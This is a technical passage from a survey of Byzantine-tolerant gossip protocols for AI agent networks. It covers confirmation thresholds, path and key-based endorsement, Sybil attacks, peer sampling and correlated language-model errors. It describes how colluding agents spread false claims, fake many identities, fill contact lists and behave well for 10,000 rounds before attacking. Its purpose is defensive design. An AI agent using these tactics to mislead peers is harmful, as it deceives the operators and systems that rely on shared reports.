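The conference summary of *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* notes that such systems still need safeguards against false gossip and unfair exclusion. The tests were also easier than judging gossip about failures, because the recipient always knew what the donor had done, while M can only infer from missing replies that X is down. The colluding agents refused to help from the first round, so regular agents could learn to avoid them. An agent that helped 98 times before cheating would have been harder to catch.

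## Setting how many peers must confirm a claim

An agent that is only 49% sure of a claim after one report can wait for more reports. Habiba and Khan want agents to act only after k peers have confirmed a claim, but they do not specify k. Byzantine fault tolerance gives a minimum for k, but that minimum works only if the operator also defines what counts as a confirmation.

### Why f + 1 confirmations

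If at most f agents are faulty and f + 1 different agents confirm that X is down, at least one of them must be honest. If there are only f confirmations, they could all have come from liars. In the running example f is 10, so an agent needs 11 confirmations.

The receiver has to know that the confirmations come from different agents. With signatures, it can check this even for relayed messages. Without signatures, it can count only the peers that contact it directly over authenticated connections.

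Fixed rules often use a smaller number. High Scalability advised waiting for two sources. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026), which tests groups of six agents, also requires two independent sources. This protects against one liar, but any two liars can get around it.

Honest agents can also be mistaken. If every agent may test X, the ten or so false alarms calculated earlier and the reports of ten liars add up to 20 confirmations of a false claim. The operator can prevent this by limiting who may confirm. Suppose only 31 agents test X, and up to 10 of them lie:

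| Confirmations required | Chance of accepting "X is down" while X is running |
|---|---|
| 11 | 19% |
| 12 | 1.9% |
| 13 | 0.1% |

Requiring 13 confirmations hardly ever blocks a true report. If X is down, each of the 21 honest testers detects it with 95% probability, and the chance that fewer than 13 do is below one in a million.

These figures assume that honest agents make unrelated mistakes, but agents that judge from the same evidence tend to be wrong together. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents reading a shared feed accepted rumours more than half the time, whether a majority vote or a judge made the decision.

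### How one liar collects eleven confirmations

Suppose a programmer adds the rule "accept a claim after 11 different peers have sent it" and leaves the rest of the gossip protocol unchanged. Agents still pass on every claim they receive, including those they have not accepted. L, one of the faulty agents, tells a single peer that X is down.

The claim spreads as fast as before, because agents relay it whether or not they accept it. After about 21 rounds, the average agent has received it 11 times, almost always from 11 different peers. Most or all of those peers are honest, but none has tested X, so the threshold delays acceptance of L's lie by only a few seconds.

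The f + 1 argument still holds, since at least one of the 11 peers is honest. But an honest peer that relays a claim has confirmed only that it heard the claim from another agent. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) uses the term "false corroboration" for the same mistake in the memories of AI agents, where an agent finds several summaries or search snippets that all derive from one source and treats them as a consensus.

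The rule can also block true claims. In the version of rumour-mongering that sends 6.7 messages per agent, most agents would never hear any claim 11 times.

Agents can avoid the trap by keeping silent about a claim until they have accepted it, so that every message they send about it is an endorsement. They can also relay claims they haven't accepted, as long as each copy lists its route or the agents that endorsed it. Researchers developed protocols for all of these approaches between 1999 and 2004.

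### Relaying only after acceptance

Malkhi, Mansour and Reiter (1999), in *On Diffusing Updates in a Byzantine Environment*, published the first analysis of gossip with such a threshold. They were working on a database with copies on many servers, where a client writes each update to some of the servers and gossip carries it to the rest. Applied to claims about X, their protocol works as follows:

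1. At least f + 1 honest agents learn the claim at the start and accept it at once.
2. In each round, every agent that has accepted the claim sends it to a random peer.
3. An agent that has not accepted it counts the different peers that have sent it, but passes nothing on.
4. When the count reaches f + 1, the agent accepts the claim and starts sending it too.

*Diffusion without false rumors* (Malkhi, Mansour and Reiter, 2003) explains why this rule stops lies when an honest agent accepts a claim only after f + 1 other agents have sent it, where f is the number of faulty agents. Suppose only faulty agents start a claim. The first honest agent to accept it would have to receive it from f + 1 faulty agents, because no honest agent would have sent it yet. There are only f faulty agents, so no honest agent ever accepts the claim.

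The protocol needs no signatures, but it is slow. Let a be the number of honest agents that hold the claim at the start, a_k the number that have accepted it after k rounds, and m_k the number of copies they have sent by then. In the worst case the faulty agents send nothing. Each new acceptance then uses up at least f + 1 copies from honest agents, so

a_k ≤ a + m_k/(f + 1).

If each holder sends one copy per round, m_k rises by at most a_k in the next round. The upper limit on the number of holders therefore grows by a factor of 1 + 1/(f + 1) per round:

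a_k ≤ a(1 + 1/(f + 1))^k.

Suppose 12 honest agents in the running example start with the claim. Their number can grow by at most about 9% per round, whereas in ordinary gossip it doubles at first. Reaching all 990 honest agents takes at least 51 rounds, since that is the smallest k for which 12 × (12/11)^k is at least 990. Ordinary gossip needs about 17 rounds, even from a single starting agent. If f were 40 and 42 honest agents started with the claim, the minimum would be 130 rounds.

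No protocol of this type can beat these limits, and random gossip falls far short of them. The 12 holders scatter their messages over 1,000 agents, so a given agent hears from a given holder only about once in 1,000 rounds. An agent must hear from 11 of the 12 before it can accept, which would take about 2,100 rounds on average if only the original holders sent messages. The first agent to accept would do so after nearly 600 rounds, or about ten minutes at one round per second.

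After this slow first phase, each new holder makes the next acceptance more likely, and the claim soon reaches everyone. Malkhi and colleagues showed that the time needed to double the initial number of holders is within a constant factor of the time needed to reach the whole group.

The first new acceptance comes much sooner when more servers hold the update at the start. The protocol was designed for Fleet, a storage system that writes each update to at least √(2(f + 1)n) servers, where n is the total number of servers. In the running example that minimum is 148, and the first new acceptance would come after about 25 rounds.

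If only a few agents hold the claim at first, they can choose recipients from a smaller set. In a second protocol, Tree-Random, agents belong to groups of 4(f + 1), or 44 in the example, and the groups form a binary tree. Each agent sends only to the top group and the two groups directly below its own. It has at most 132 possible recipients, so they hear from 11 different senders much sooner. In simulations, Tree-Random was much faster when the number of starting holders barely exceeded the threshold, while plain random gossip was faster with an initial set as large as Fleet's. But under Tree-Random, each member of the top group receives seven or eight messages per round instead of one. Malkhi and colleagues proved that some trade-off between delay and load is unavoidable.

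### Sending the path along with the claim

During the slow first phase, many agents have heard the claim several times but may not pass it on. Minsky and Schneider (2003), in *Tolerating malicious gossip*, let them do so. Pavlovič (2009), in *Scalable Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Gossip*, calls their method path verification and describes it in these steps:

1. More than f honest agents hold the claim at the start. Each offers it with an empty path.
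2. In each round, every agent asks a random peer for what it has. Suppose D asks C, and C replies with the claim and a path.
3. D adds C's name to the path. D can now pass this copy on, even though it has not accepted the claim.
4. D accepts the claim when it has f + 1 copies whose paths have no agent in common.

This is Dolev's rule for separate paths, applied to gossip. Because each receiver records its sender's name, 10 liars can produce at most 10 separate paths for a lie that only they started. If a claim arrives by 11 separate paths, at least one path contains only honest agents, including the agent at its start. *Exact Byzantine Consensus on Arbitrary Directed Graphs under Local Broadcast Model* (2019) uses the same reasoning for networks with one-way links.

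For example, suppose f is 1 and D has three copies of a claim, which came through B and E, B and F, and C and G. The two copies through B count as one, because B could have invented the claim. With the copy through C and G, D has the two separate paths it needs. If L alone had started the claim, every path would contain L, so D would never count more than one.

If agents kept every copy, the number of copies would grow exponentially, so each agent stores a limited number of recent ones. In the simplest version, each agent sends its youngest copy when a peer asks. Young copies have short paths, which are less likely to overlap.

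Pavlovič shows simulations of 1,000 agents in which path verification was faster than relaying only after acceptance. Running both methods in parallel was faster still, because path verification starts quickly and the older method finishes quickly. Sending a bundle of copies at each contact instead of one greatly reduced the delay. But in every version, the delay grew in proportion to f. Each separate path has to end with a different peer that D contacted itself, so with one contact per round, D needs at least 11 rounds when f is 10.

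The receiver also has to search its copies for a set of separate paths. This problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly in every case. With 30 stored copies, there are about 55 million possible groups of 11. Good search methods avoid checking most of them, but the work can still grow quickly as f rises.

*Grading the Narrators* (2026) proposes a similar rule for AI systems that share knowledge. It borrows from scholars of hadith, the reports about the Prophet Muhammad, who judged each report by its chain of narrators. Several chains that share no narrator can raise a claim's grade, up to a fixed limit, but at least one chain must meet a minimum standard on its own. Path verification has no such standard, so a path through ten unreliable agents counts as much as one directly from a witness.

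### Endorsing with shared keys

*Collective Endorsement and the Dissemination Problem in Malicious Environments* (Lakshmanan, Manohar and colleagues, 2004) has agents attach evidence of who endorsed a claim, so that receivers don't need to know the route it took. The evidence is a set of message authentication codes (MACs), which are short tags computed from a message and a secret key. Any agent with the same key can check a tag but could also have made it, so a MAC is weaker evidence than a signature, which only one agent can produce.

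The protocol depends on the operator handing out keys so that any two agents share exactly one. The operator chooses a prime p, creates p² + p keys and gives each agent p + 1 of them. Most of the keys form a p-by-p grid, and each agent gets the keys along one line through it. Two agents whose lines have different slopes share the key where the lines cross. Agents whose lines have the same slope share an additional key outside the grid. For 1,000 agents, p can be 37, which gives 1,406 keys, with 38 for each agent. A separate key for every pair would require 499,500 keys.

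Since L shares only one key with D, L can make only one tag that D will accept as valid. If D verifies 11 tags made with different keys, not counting any that it made itself, at least 11 agents must have taken part. A claim then spreads as follows:

1. The agents that hold the claim at the start accept it and make a tag with each of their keys.
2. In each round, every agent asks a random peer for all the tags it has.
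3. The agent checks the tags for which it has the key and discards invalid ones. It stores the rest unchecked and passes them on when asked.
4. When it has verified f + 1 tags, it accepts the claim and adds tags made with its remaining keys.

Tags spread as fast as ordinary gossip because agents relay them before accepting the claim. Some agents accept the claim after receiving the first tags and then send their own, which lead the others to accept it. Without faulty agents, the whole process takes at most about twice as long as the best ordinary gossip.

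Faulty agents can cause delays by sending random bits as tags. An agent without the right key can't tell a real tag from a fake one, and if it always kept the first version it received, a fake could block the real tag. In simulations, replacing the stored tag with each new version worked better, and preferring versions from peers that have the key worked better still. Unchecked tags can't fill an agent's memory, because the agent stores only one tag per key for each claim.

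Lakshmanan and colleagues simulated 840 servers with f = 10 and an update that started at 12 honest servers. In a typical run, the update spread through the group within 20 rounds. Relaying only after acceptance would take at least 49 rounds here, and random gossip would take hundreds. In further simulations with 1,000 servers, each additional faulty server delayed the update by about one round, and the average delay stayed below 24 rounds. Raising f made little difference to the delay as long as the number of servers that actually misbehaved stayed the same. A cautious operator can therefore choose a high f without slowing normal operation much, although the update then has to start at more servers. For f = 10 and about 1,000 servers, Lakshmanan and colleagues recommend starting the update at 23 or 24 servers.

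They also compared their protocol with path verification on 30 Linux machines, using 15-second rounds. The delay of both protocols depended on the number of faulty machines, but that of path verification also depended on f. Their protocol used slightly less computing time, but its messages averaged about 30 to 75 kilobytes, compared with 1 to 8 for path verification, and grew as updates became more frequent.

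The attacks in this test were simple. Faulty machines sent random tags in one protocol and empty replies in the other, so none tried to mislead path verification with invented paths. Thirty machines are also too few to show how message sizes grow. With 1,000 agents and 16-byte tags, a full set of tags for one claim takes about 22 kilobytes, and an agent may send it at every contact.

### Choosing among the protocols

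The table compares the protocols for a fan-out of one. The delays are approximate growth rates and leave out constant factors.

| | Malkhi and colleagues (1999) | Minsky and Schneider | Lakshmanan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent accepts after | f + 1 peers that have accepted contact it | f + 1 copies arrive by separate paths | it verifies f + 1 tags |
| Delay | At least (f + 1) × log(n/a), and much more with few starting holders | log n + f | log n + number of agents that actually misbehave |
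| Message contents | The claim | The claim and one or more paths | The claim and up to p² + p tags |
| Average message in the 30-machine test | Not tested | 1 to 8 kilobytes | 30 to 75 kilobytes |
| Computation | Counting senders | Searching for separate paths, which can become very slow for large f | About p + 1 tag calculations per claim |

All of these protocols avoid signatures, which Lakshmanan and colleagues considered too demanding for large amounts of data. They noted that signatures reduce the problem to ordinary gossip. In a system whose agents already have certificates, each witness can sign its own confirmation, and relays can copy it unchanged. Eleven confirmations of about 100 bytes each take up roughly one kilobyte and spread at normal gossip speed. This is usually the simplest choice today. Shared keys suit systems in which one operator controls all the agents and wants checks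 that take little computation. Path verification needs only connections that identify the sender.

The repetition trap can also occur with signatures. If agents sign every claim they receive, L's lie will soon carry 11 valid signatures. An agent should sign "I tested X and got no reply" only if it has done so. The "basis" field in the claim record separates such observations from hearsay, and receivers should count only the observations.

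### A true warning from a single witness

Each of these protocols assumes that some number of honest agents, at least f + 1, hold the claim at the start. This is reasonable for a database, where a client can write an update to as many servers as necessary. But the assumption doesn't hold if M is the only agent that has noticed X's failure.

If agents relay a claim only after accepting it, M keeps sending its warning, but each recipient counts only one sender and does not relay it. With path verification, the warning reaches everyone, but every path starts with M. With shared keys, no agent can verify more than one of M's tags. In each case, the other agents never accept that X is down.

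A cleverer way of counting cannot solve this. Compare two situations:

- X is down. Ten honest agents have noticed and report it, and no other agent has tested X.
- X is running. Ten faulty agents report it down, and no other agent has tested X.

The other agents may receive exactly the same messages in both situations, so if they accept the true warning, they will also accept the lie. Signatures don't help, because the liars have valid keys too. A system that can't be fooled by ten lying witnesses must therefore also ignore ten truthful ones, unless it gets evidence from another source.

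An agent that receives an unconfirmed warning that "agent X is down" can ping X and report what it finds. M's warning could prompt the 31 testers from the earlier example to do this, and if X is really down, they will almost certainly supply 13 confirmations within seconds. If L has made up the warning, the testers waste 31 pings, and the limits on how often each key may send claims keep L from repeating this constantly. This works only if agents can relay warnings they haven't accepted, so the 1999 protocol is a poor fit. The other protocols can carry such warnings if relays clearly mark them as unconfirmed.

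A smaller panel is enough if faulty agents can't influence who is on it. Suppose the system picks five testers at random from the 1,000 agents and requires three of them to agree. The chance that at least three of the five are among the ten faulty agents is about one in 140,000. As with the Fireflies monitors, this protection disappears if an attacker can look up the testers and break into them.

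Some claims don't need confirmation from several peers. Fireflies accepts an accusation against X from a single monitor because X has time to rebut it. This works for claims about agents that can respond, but not for claims about objects such as a batch of defective parts. The receiver may also trust one source completely. In the protocol from *Efficient update diffusion in Byzantine environments* (Malkhi, Rodeh and colleagues, 2001), a server accepts an update either directly from its source or from f + 1 other servers. If X signs a notice that it will shut down at noon for maintenance, other agents can act on it without further confirmation.

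### A lower threshold for reversible actions

Different actions can have different thresholds, so an agent can take the cheap, reversible steps described earlier while it waits for more confirmations. For "agent X is down", an operator might set these levels:

| Action | Harm if X is running | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Ping X | One extra message | Any report |
| Hold back new work for up to 10 seconds | A short delay | One report from an agent entitled to test X |
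| Send new work elsewhere for 5 minutes | X is partly idle | The agent's own failed test, or 3 of 5 random testers |
| Take over X's unfinished tasks | Duplicated work | 13 of 31 testers |
| Delete data stored on X | Permanent loss | 13 of 31 testers and approval by a person |

A low threshold lets each liar do a little damage, so the operator should work out how much all the liars could do together. Suppose one report makes agents hold back new work from X for ten seconds, and each agent may report X once every five minutes. Ten liars taking turns could keep new work from X for 100 seconds of every five minutes. If agents end the hold as soon as X answers a ping, each false report keeps work from X for perhaps a second. Provisional steps should also expire automatically, or they can become permanent even though no agent has accepted the claim.

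This approach helps less when nobody can repeat the observation and the action is hard to undo. Suppose an inspection agent reports a dangerous defect in a batch that has already left the factory. If the operator waits for 11 witnesses, it will never recall the batch, but if it acts on one report, a single faulty agent can trigger a recall. The operator has to compare the harm each mistake would cause, as in the earlier formula, or have a second agent inspect each batch before it leaves.

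### Trimming extreme numbers

Agents that share estimates, such as the number of tasks in X's queue, rarely report exactly the same value, so counting identical confirmations doesn't work. The median solves this for a receiver that can collect all the reports at once. In gossip, agents usually keep a running estimate and adjust it after each exchange. A method called W-MSR (weighted mean-subsequence-reduced), which Heath LeBlanc and colleagues analyzed in 2013, protects such estimates by discarding extreme values. In each round, an agent does the following:

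1. It collects its neighbors' current estimates and sorts them together with its own.
2. Among the values above its own, it discards the f highest, or all of them if there are fewer than f.
3. It does the same with the f lowest values below its own.
4. It averages the remaining values, including its own, and uses the result as its new estimate.

The average can give some values more weight than others, but equal weights are enough to show the effect. Suppose f is 1 and four honest agents estimate X's queue at 44, 48, 50 and 56 tasks. A fifth agent, L, tells everyone 10,000. The agent with an estimate of 50 discards 10,000 and 44, then averages 48, 50 and 56 to get 51.3. Without trimming, its new estimate would be about 2,040. The honest agents' estimates change as follows:

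| Agent | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44 | 49.5 | 50.9 |
| B | 48 | 51.3 | 51.3 |
| C | 50 | 51.3 | 51.3 |
| D | 56 | 51.3 | 51.3 |

L can avoid being trimmed by reporting a moderate number, such as 55. But L can shift the result only within the range of the honest estimates, as with the median. The honest agents' true average was 49.5, and they settled on 51.3.

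W-MSR needs a well-connected network. Suppose 1,000 agents form two groups of 500, with every agent linked to all the others in its own group but to only one agent in the other. If one group starts at 40 and the other at 60, each agent sees a single value from the other group and discards it as extreme. The groups never agree, even if every agent is honest. Now suppose no honest agent has more than f faulty neighbors. LeBlanc and colleagues proved that the honest agents converge if, for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with 2f + 1 or more neighbors outside that group.

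Random gossip also delivers values too slowly for a large f. When f is 10, an agent may discard up to 20 values per update, so it needs at least 21 from other agents to be sure of having one left. With one contact per round, each update takes 21 rounds or more, and the older values may be out of date by then.

Trimming also removes true reports that are unusual. If only one agent notices that X's queue has jumped to 10,000 tasks, the others will discard its estimate just as they discard L's. That agent should send a separate claim that X is overloaded, which the others can check by asking X for its queue length or timing how long X takes to finish a small task.

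## Checking that the confirming peers are independent

A second report that agent X is down may almost settle the matter, or it may add nothing. After one report, the probability that X is down is 49%. If another agent tests X separately, with the same error rates, and also reports it down, the probability rises to 99%:

(0.95² × 0.01) / (0.95² × 0.01 + 0.01² × 0.99) ≈ 0.99.

The claim is false only if both agents raise a false alarm at once, which happens in one in 10,000 tests of a running agent. But if the second agent just repeats what the first told it, the probability stays at 49%. Which case applies depends on who runs the two agents, what evidence they used and whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

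### One party behind many names

The running example requires 11 confirmations because at most 10 agents are faulty. A party that runs 11 agents can meet that threshold alone. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) named this attack and showed how hard it is to prevent without a central authority that checks identities.

An agent knows strangers only through their messages. Two strangers can prove that they are two only by doing something that one could not do alone, such as storing twice as much data or solving two puzzles in the time allowed for one. In a typical puzzle, the stranger must find an input whose hash ends in a given number of zeros. Each extra binary zero doubles the work, while checking the answer takes one quick calculation. Douceur proved four limits on such tests:

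- The test must be easy enough for the weakest honest agent, so a party with 11 times that agent's resources can pass as 11 agents.
- If a receiver tests strangers one after another, a single machine can take the tests in turn and pass as any number of agents.
- If a receiver also accepts anyone that 11 accepted agents vouch for, a party that gets 11 false names accepted can vouch for as many more as it likes. Ten faulty agents with the combined resources of 21 weak machines can always do this.
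- If honest agents test strangers at different times, one weak machine can show a different name to each group of 11. With 990 honest agents, it collects vouchers for 90 names.

Douceur concluded that safety requires all participants to have nearly equal resources and to be tested at the same time, and that a large system cannot meet these conditions. His model also made defense easier, because every honest message in it arrives.

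Software agents are especially easy to multiply. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 1.5 million agents on Moltbook traced back to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 agents each. Even if none of those people meant any harm, 11 matching reports on such a network could all come from one person's agents.

### What the remedies cost

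Certification is the strongest remedy, but *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gave no method for ensuring that each party gets only one identity. In practice, someone has to check identities by hand or in person, which is expensive and can slow down a large system. The authority must also find and revoke lost or stolen identities. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes tying every agent to a legal owner who has passed an identity check, so that adding each new owner has a real-world cost.

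Even careful certification does not stop one owner from running many certified agents. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists among its threats a swarm of agents controlled by one party, each with its own valid identity. Certificates should therefore name the owner, and receivers should count all of an owner's agents as one confirmation.

Some systems depend on certification implicitly. Agents that use internet addresses as identities, for example, rely on the organisations that assign those addresses. Douceur warned that a change to the addressing rules, made for unrelated reasons, could remove this protection.

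Another remedy is to require a deposit from each participant, as *AetherWeave* (Alpturer, Doumanidis and Zohar, 2026) does. The deposit is locked up on a blockchain, and anyone with proof that the participant broke certain rules can destroy it. An attacker needs a tenth of the deposits to run a tenth of the identities. However, honest participants also have to tie up money, and a rich attacker can still buy influence.

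Operators can also give newcomers little weight. In *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for knowledge bases that agents maintain, m false identities add at most m times the minimum voting weight. That total may still be too much. If a newcomer's vote counts for 0.05, 500 new agents have the weight of 25 full votes, more than twice the 11 that the example requires. *Deliberative Curation* therefore also recommends limiting how quickly identities can appear and charging their operators fees. Low weights have another drawback, because an honest newcomer may be the only agent to notice a failure.

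### How liars fill a contact list

When an agent knows only a short list of contacts, as in the architecture of Khan and colleagues, a small number of liars can fill that list. The agent will then ask mostly liars for confirmation, even though liars are rare overall.

*Brahms* (Bortnikov, Gurevich and colleagues, 2008) describes two ways liars can fill an agent's list of peers with other liars. Agents learn about new peers through pushes, in which a peer announces itself, and pulls, in which they ask a peer for its list. Liars can flood an agent with pushes, and they can answer every pull with a list of liars. If half the peers on every honest agent's list are liars, an agent that pulls from two honest peers and two liars receives entries that are 75% liars, and the share grows in later rounds.

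Their protocol, Brahms, resists these attacks as follows:

1. Sending a push has a cost, for example a small puzzle, so that liars cannot flood everyone at once.
2. An agent that receives more pushes than expected in a round leaves its list unchanged.
3. Otherwise it rebuilds the list from fixed shares, such as 45% from pushes, 45% from pulls and 10% from a separate history sample.
4. For each place in the history sample, the agent picks a random hash function and keeps the peer with the lowest hash value it has seen so far. It pings these peers from time to time and starts afresh for any place whose peer has gone.

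Repeating a name does not change its hash value, so a name that arrives 1,000 times has no better chance of entering the history sample than one that arrives once.

Let x be the faulty share of honest agents' contact lists, p the liars' share of all pushes and φ their share of the population. If α, β and γ are the shares of the list that come from pushes, pulls and history, the expected value of x in the next round is

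αp / (p + (1 − p)(1 − x)) + β(2x − x²) + γφ.

The first term grows with x because honest agents waste more of their pushes on liars as their lists get worse. The second term covers pulls, which return a faulty entry if the peer is a liar or if an honest peer passes on a bad entry. If liars send pushes in proportion to their numbers, the lists settle at these levels:

| Faulty share of the population | Faulty share of lists without history | With 10% from history |
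|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 5% |
| 10% | 39% | 30% |
| 20% | 64% | 52% |
| 33% | 100% | 76% |

The history sample itself does much better. In simulations with up to 4,000 agents, 20% of them faulty, the share of faulty agents in the sample rose at first and then fell to the true 20%. The sample also protected new agents. Without it, liars who concentrated on a new agent with a list of 20 peers cut that agent off after about ten rounds on average.

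An agent that needs confirmations should therefore choose testers from its history sample, not its contact list. In the earlier example, three of five testers had to agree. When 1% of agents were faulty and all were equally likely to be chosen, the chance of a faulty majority was one in 140,000. If the agent chose from a list that was 5% faulty, the chance would be about one in 1,000.

Brahms assumes that no party uses several names. *BASALT* (2021) tries to work without this assumption. It fills the whole list by random ranking, as Brahms does for its history sample, and it ranks peers by blocks of internet addresses so that thousands of addresses from one provider gain little. This cut the largest provider's potential influence from over 99.99% to 21%. In a live test, the attackers' share fell from 18.8% to 1.13%. In simulations, BASALT converged with up to 30% faulty agents, while Brahms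 failed once 20% were faulty, although it had handled that level in its designers' own simulations.

These figures depend on the attack. In *Hopper*, Mukam, Bruneau-Queyreix and Reveillere (2026) simulated 1,000 agents, each with a list of 20 names. The liars followed the rules for 10,000 rounds before attacking. This delay defeated AUPE, an earlier protocol that counts how often each name has appeared and discounts the frequent ones, because by then the liars' counts looked like everyone else's. When 20% of the agents were liars, their share of the lists jumped to 68%.

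Hopper halves its counts whenever its memory fills up, so that recent behaviour matters more. It did better than Brahms and BASALT in the same test. With 10% liars, its lists were no worse than a random choice, but the faulty share rose to 26% with 20% liars, 47% with 30% and 70% with 40%. An operator who expects more than about 10% liars should not rely on sampling alone.

If an agent joins through a dishonest peer, every name it learns may come from liars. AetherWeave cannot always prevent this, but it can alert the agent. Each agent uses secret random numbers to decide which names it will accept, so liars cannot add extra names of their own. They can only withhold honest ones, which leaves the agent with fewer names than it should find. In a population of 1,000, it might expect about 63 names. If it finds only a handful, it warns its operator or tries another starting peer.

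### Counting tests instead of messages

Honest agents with different owners can still confirm a claim using the same evidence. Suppose M tests X and tells A, B and D that X is down, and then B and D each pass the report on to A. A has three messages, all based on one test. If A treated them as three independent tests, it would put the probability that X is down at 99.99% instead of 49%.

The error can also compound. A tells B that X is probably down, B becomes more confident and says so, and A takes B's confidence as new support. After a few exchanges both are nearly certain, although neither has any new evidence about X.

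A should count the original tests, which the claim record can list. Suppose B's claim rests on its own test and M's, while D's rests on M's test and E's. That makes four tests in total, but M's appears twice, so A should count three. If a claim doesn't list the tests it rests on, A should assume it repeats something A already has.

Agents that run separate tests may still rely on the same data source. If ten agents each read the same status page, their claims have ten origins but rest on one piece of evidence, and an error on the page will make them all wrong. The record should therefore name the data source, and receivers should count each source once.

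Krishnamaneni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculated how shared evidence affects a vote among nine agents. Each agent normally errs 20% of the time, but in 10% of cases a shared failure raises the error rate to 80%. A simple majority is then wrong in 11.6% of all cases, and the shared failures cause about 85% of those errors.

He then added a verifier that errs 2% of the time but checks only some of the votes. Checking the close votes cut the error rate to 7.9%, compared with 9.1% for the same number of random checks. But when the shared failure made agents wrong 90% of the time, random checks did better, with an error rate of 9.4% against 10.0%. A bad failure makes nearly all the agents agree on the wrong answer, so the vote is not close and does not get checked. An operator should check even a unanimous result against a different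 source before taking an irreversible step.

### Combining estimates that may overlap

Agents that share numerical estimates often merge them into one figure and lose track of which estimates went into it. Suppose A estimates X's queue at 50 tasks, with a standard error of 6. A tells B, and B later sends the same estimate back. If A treats this as a new measurement, the standard error falls to 4.2. Counting the same estimate nine times would reduce it to 2, though no agent has looked at the queue again.

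Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann proposed a solution in 1997 called covariance intersection. It combines two estimates safely even when no agent knows how much they overlap. If the estimates are u₁ and u₂, with variances (squared standard errors) V₁ and V₂, the combined variance V and estimate u are

1/V = w/V₁ + (1 − w)/V₂

u = V × (w × u₁/V₁ + (1 − w) × u₂/V₂),

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. Ordinary averaging of independent estimates uses the same formulas but gives both a full weight of 1. Here the weights add up to 1, so two copies with a variance of 36 still give 36.

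For a single number, the method is most precise when all the weight goes to the better estimate. It is more useful when agents estimate several things. Suppose M knows X's queue length with a variance of 4 but its time per task only with a variance of 100, and D's variances are the reverse. With w = 0.5, the combined variance is 7.7 for both quantities. If the estimates were independent, ordinary averaging would give 3.8, so in that case the method's caution roughly doubles the variance.

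A similar rule for yes-or-no claims averages the strengths of two reports instead of adding them. If A cannot tell whether two reports of X's failure are based on the same test, this rule leaves the probability at 49%.

If neither input overstates its precision, the combined estimate won't either. A liar can break that condition by claiming a tiny variance for a false number. Receivers should set each sender's variance from its past errors, or discard extreme values before combining the estimates.

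### How often language models make the same mistake

Agents with different owners and different evidence may still misread their evidence in the same way, especially if they use similar language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on two public collections of multiple-choice results. In one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In the other, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

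Those percentages measure how often two models agree when both are wrong, but not how often one is wrong when the other is. The second figure matters more to a receiver checking a claim like "agent X is down", because two agents that are wrong about such a claim always agree. Studies usually report it as a correlation, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. For human forecasters, the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) found correlations of 0.53 to 0.69 among three models that decided how prediction markets had turned out. Each model was right about 82% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority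 vote would have been right about 91% of the time. The actual vote was less accurate, typically because the models had retrieved the same poor evidence.

Using models from different companies does not reliably make their errors independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges of other models' answers. Leading models from different providers had an error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Gemini models. The correlation between leading and open-weight models was only 0.07. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma judge and a Qwen judge made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. But model family can matter. On questions about images, *Hidden Clones* (2026) found a correlation of 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them.

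Copies of one model are usually less independent than different models. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) measured correlations of 0.53 to 0.97 between repeated answers from the same model. A shared prompt can also add a common error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that, for six models making rough numerical estimates, differences between prompt versions accounted for up to 11% of the variation in errors.

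A standard formula turns a correlation ρ into the number of independent votes that N votes are worth:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

| Error correlation | 11 confirmations are worth | 31 are worth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 31 | None |
| 0.07 | 6.5 | 10 | 14.3 |
| 0.42 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.77 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

At a correlation of 0.42, going from 11 confirmations to 31 adds almost no independent evidence. The formula describes how much the average of the votes varies, so it is only a rough guide to the rare cases in which many peers fail together.

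### From 99% back to 60%

Suppose two agents test X, and whenever the first raises a false alarm, the second repeats it 60% of the time. They still detect real failures independently. The 60% is an assumption for this example and has nothing to do with the 60% that Kim and colleagues measured. With both agents reporting X down, the probability is

(0.95² × 0.01) / (0.95² × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.6 × 0.99) ≈ 0.60.

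| Evidence that X is down | Probability |
|---|---|
| One report | 49% |
| Two relays of one report | 49% |
| Two reports, false alarm repeated 60% of the time | 60% |
| Two reports, repeated 30% of the time | 75% |
| Two reports, repeated 10% of the time | 90% |
| Two independent reports | 99% |

If each further agent also repeated the false alarm 60% of the time, it would take 11 reports to provide as much evidence as two independent ones. An agent that needs 91% certainty before taking over X's work would act on two independent reports, but not on two reports when the second agent repeats false alarms this often.

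When the false alarm rate is as low as 1%, the repeat rate nearly equals the correlation, so a repeat rate of 60% means a correlation of about 0.6. That is within the range of several measurements above, but those came from exam questions, forecasts and judgments, not from detecting failed agents. An operator can measure the repeat rate by giving two agents the same records of healthy machines and counting how often the second repeats the first one's false alarms. This takes many records because, with 1% false alarms, 10,000 records give only about 100 cases, enough to estimate a repeat rate near 60% to within about ten percentage points.

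### What shared mistakes do to f

Byzantine fault tolerance can handle up to f faults, even when they share a cause. Shared models, prompts and data sources make it easy to exceed that number.

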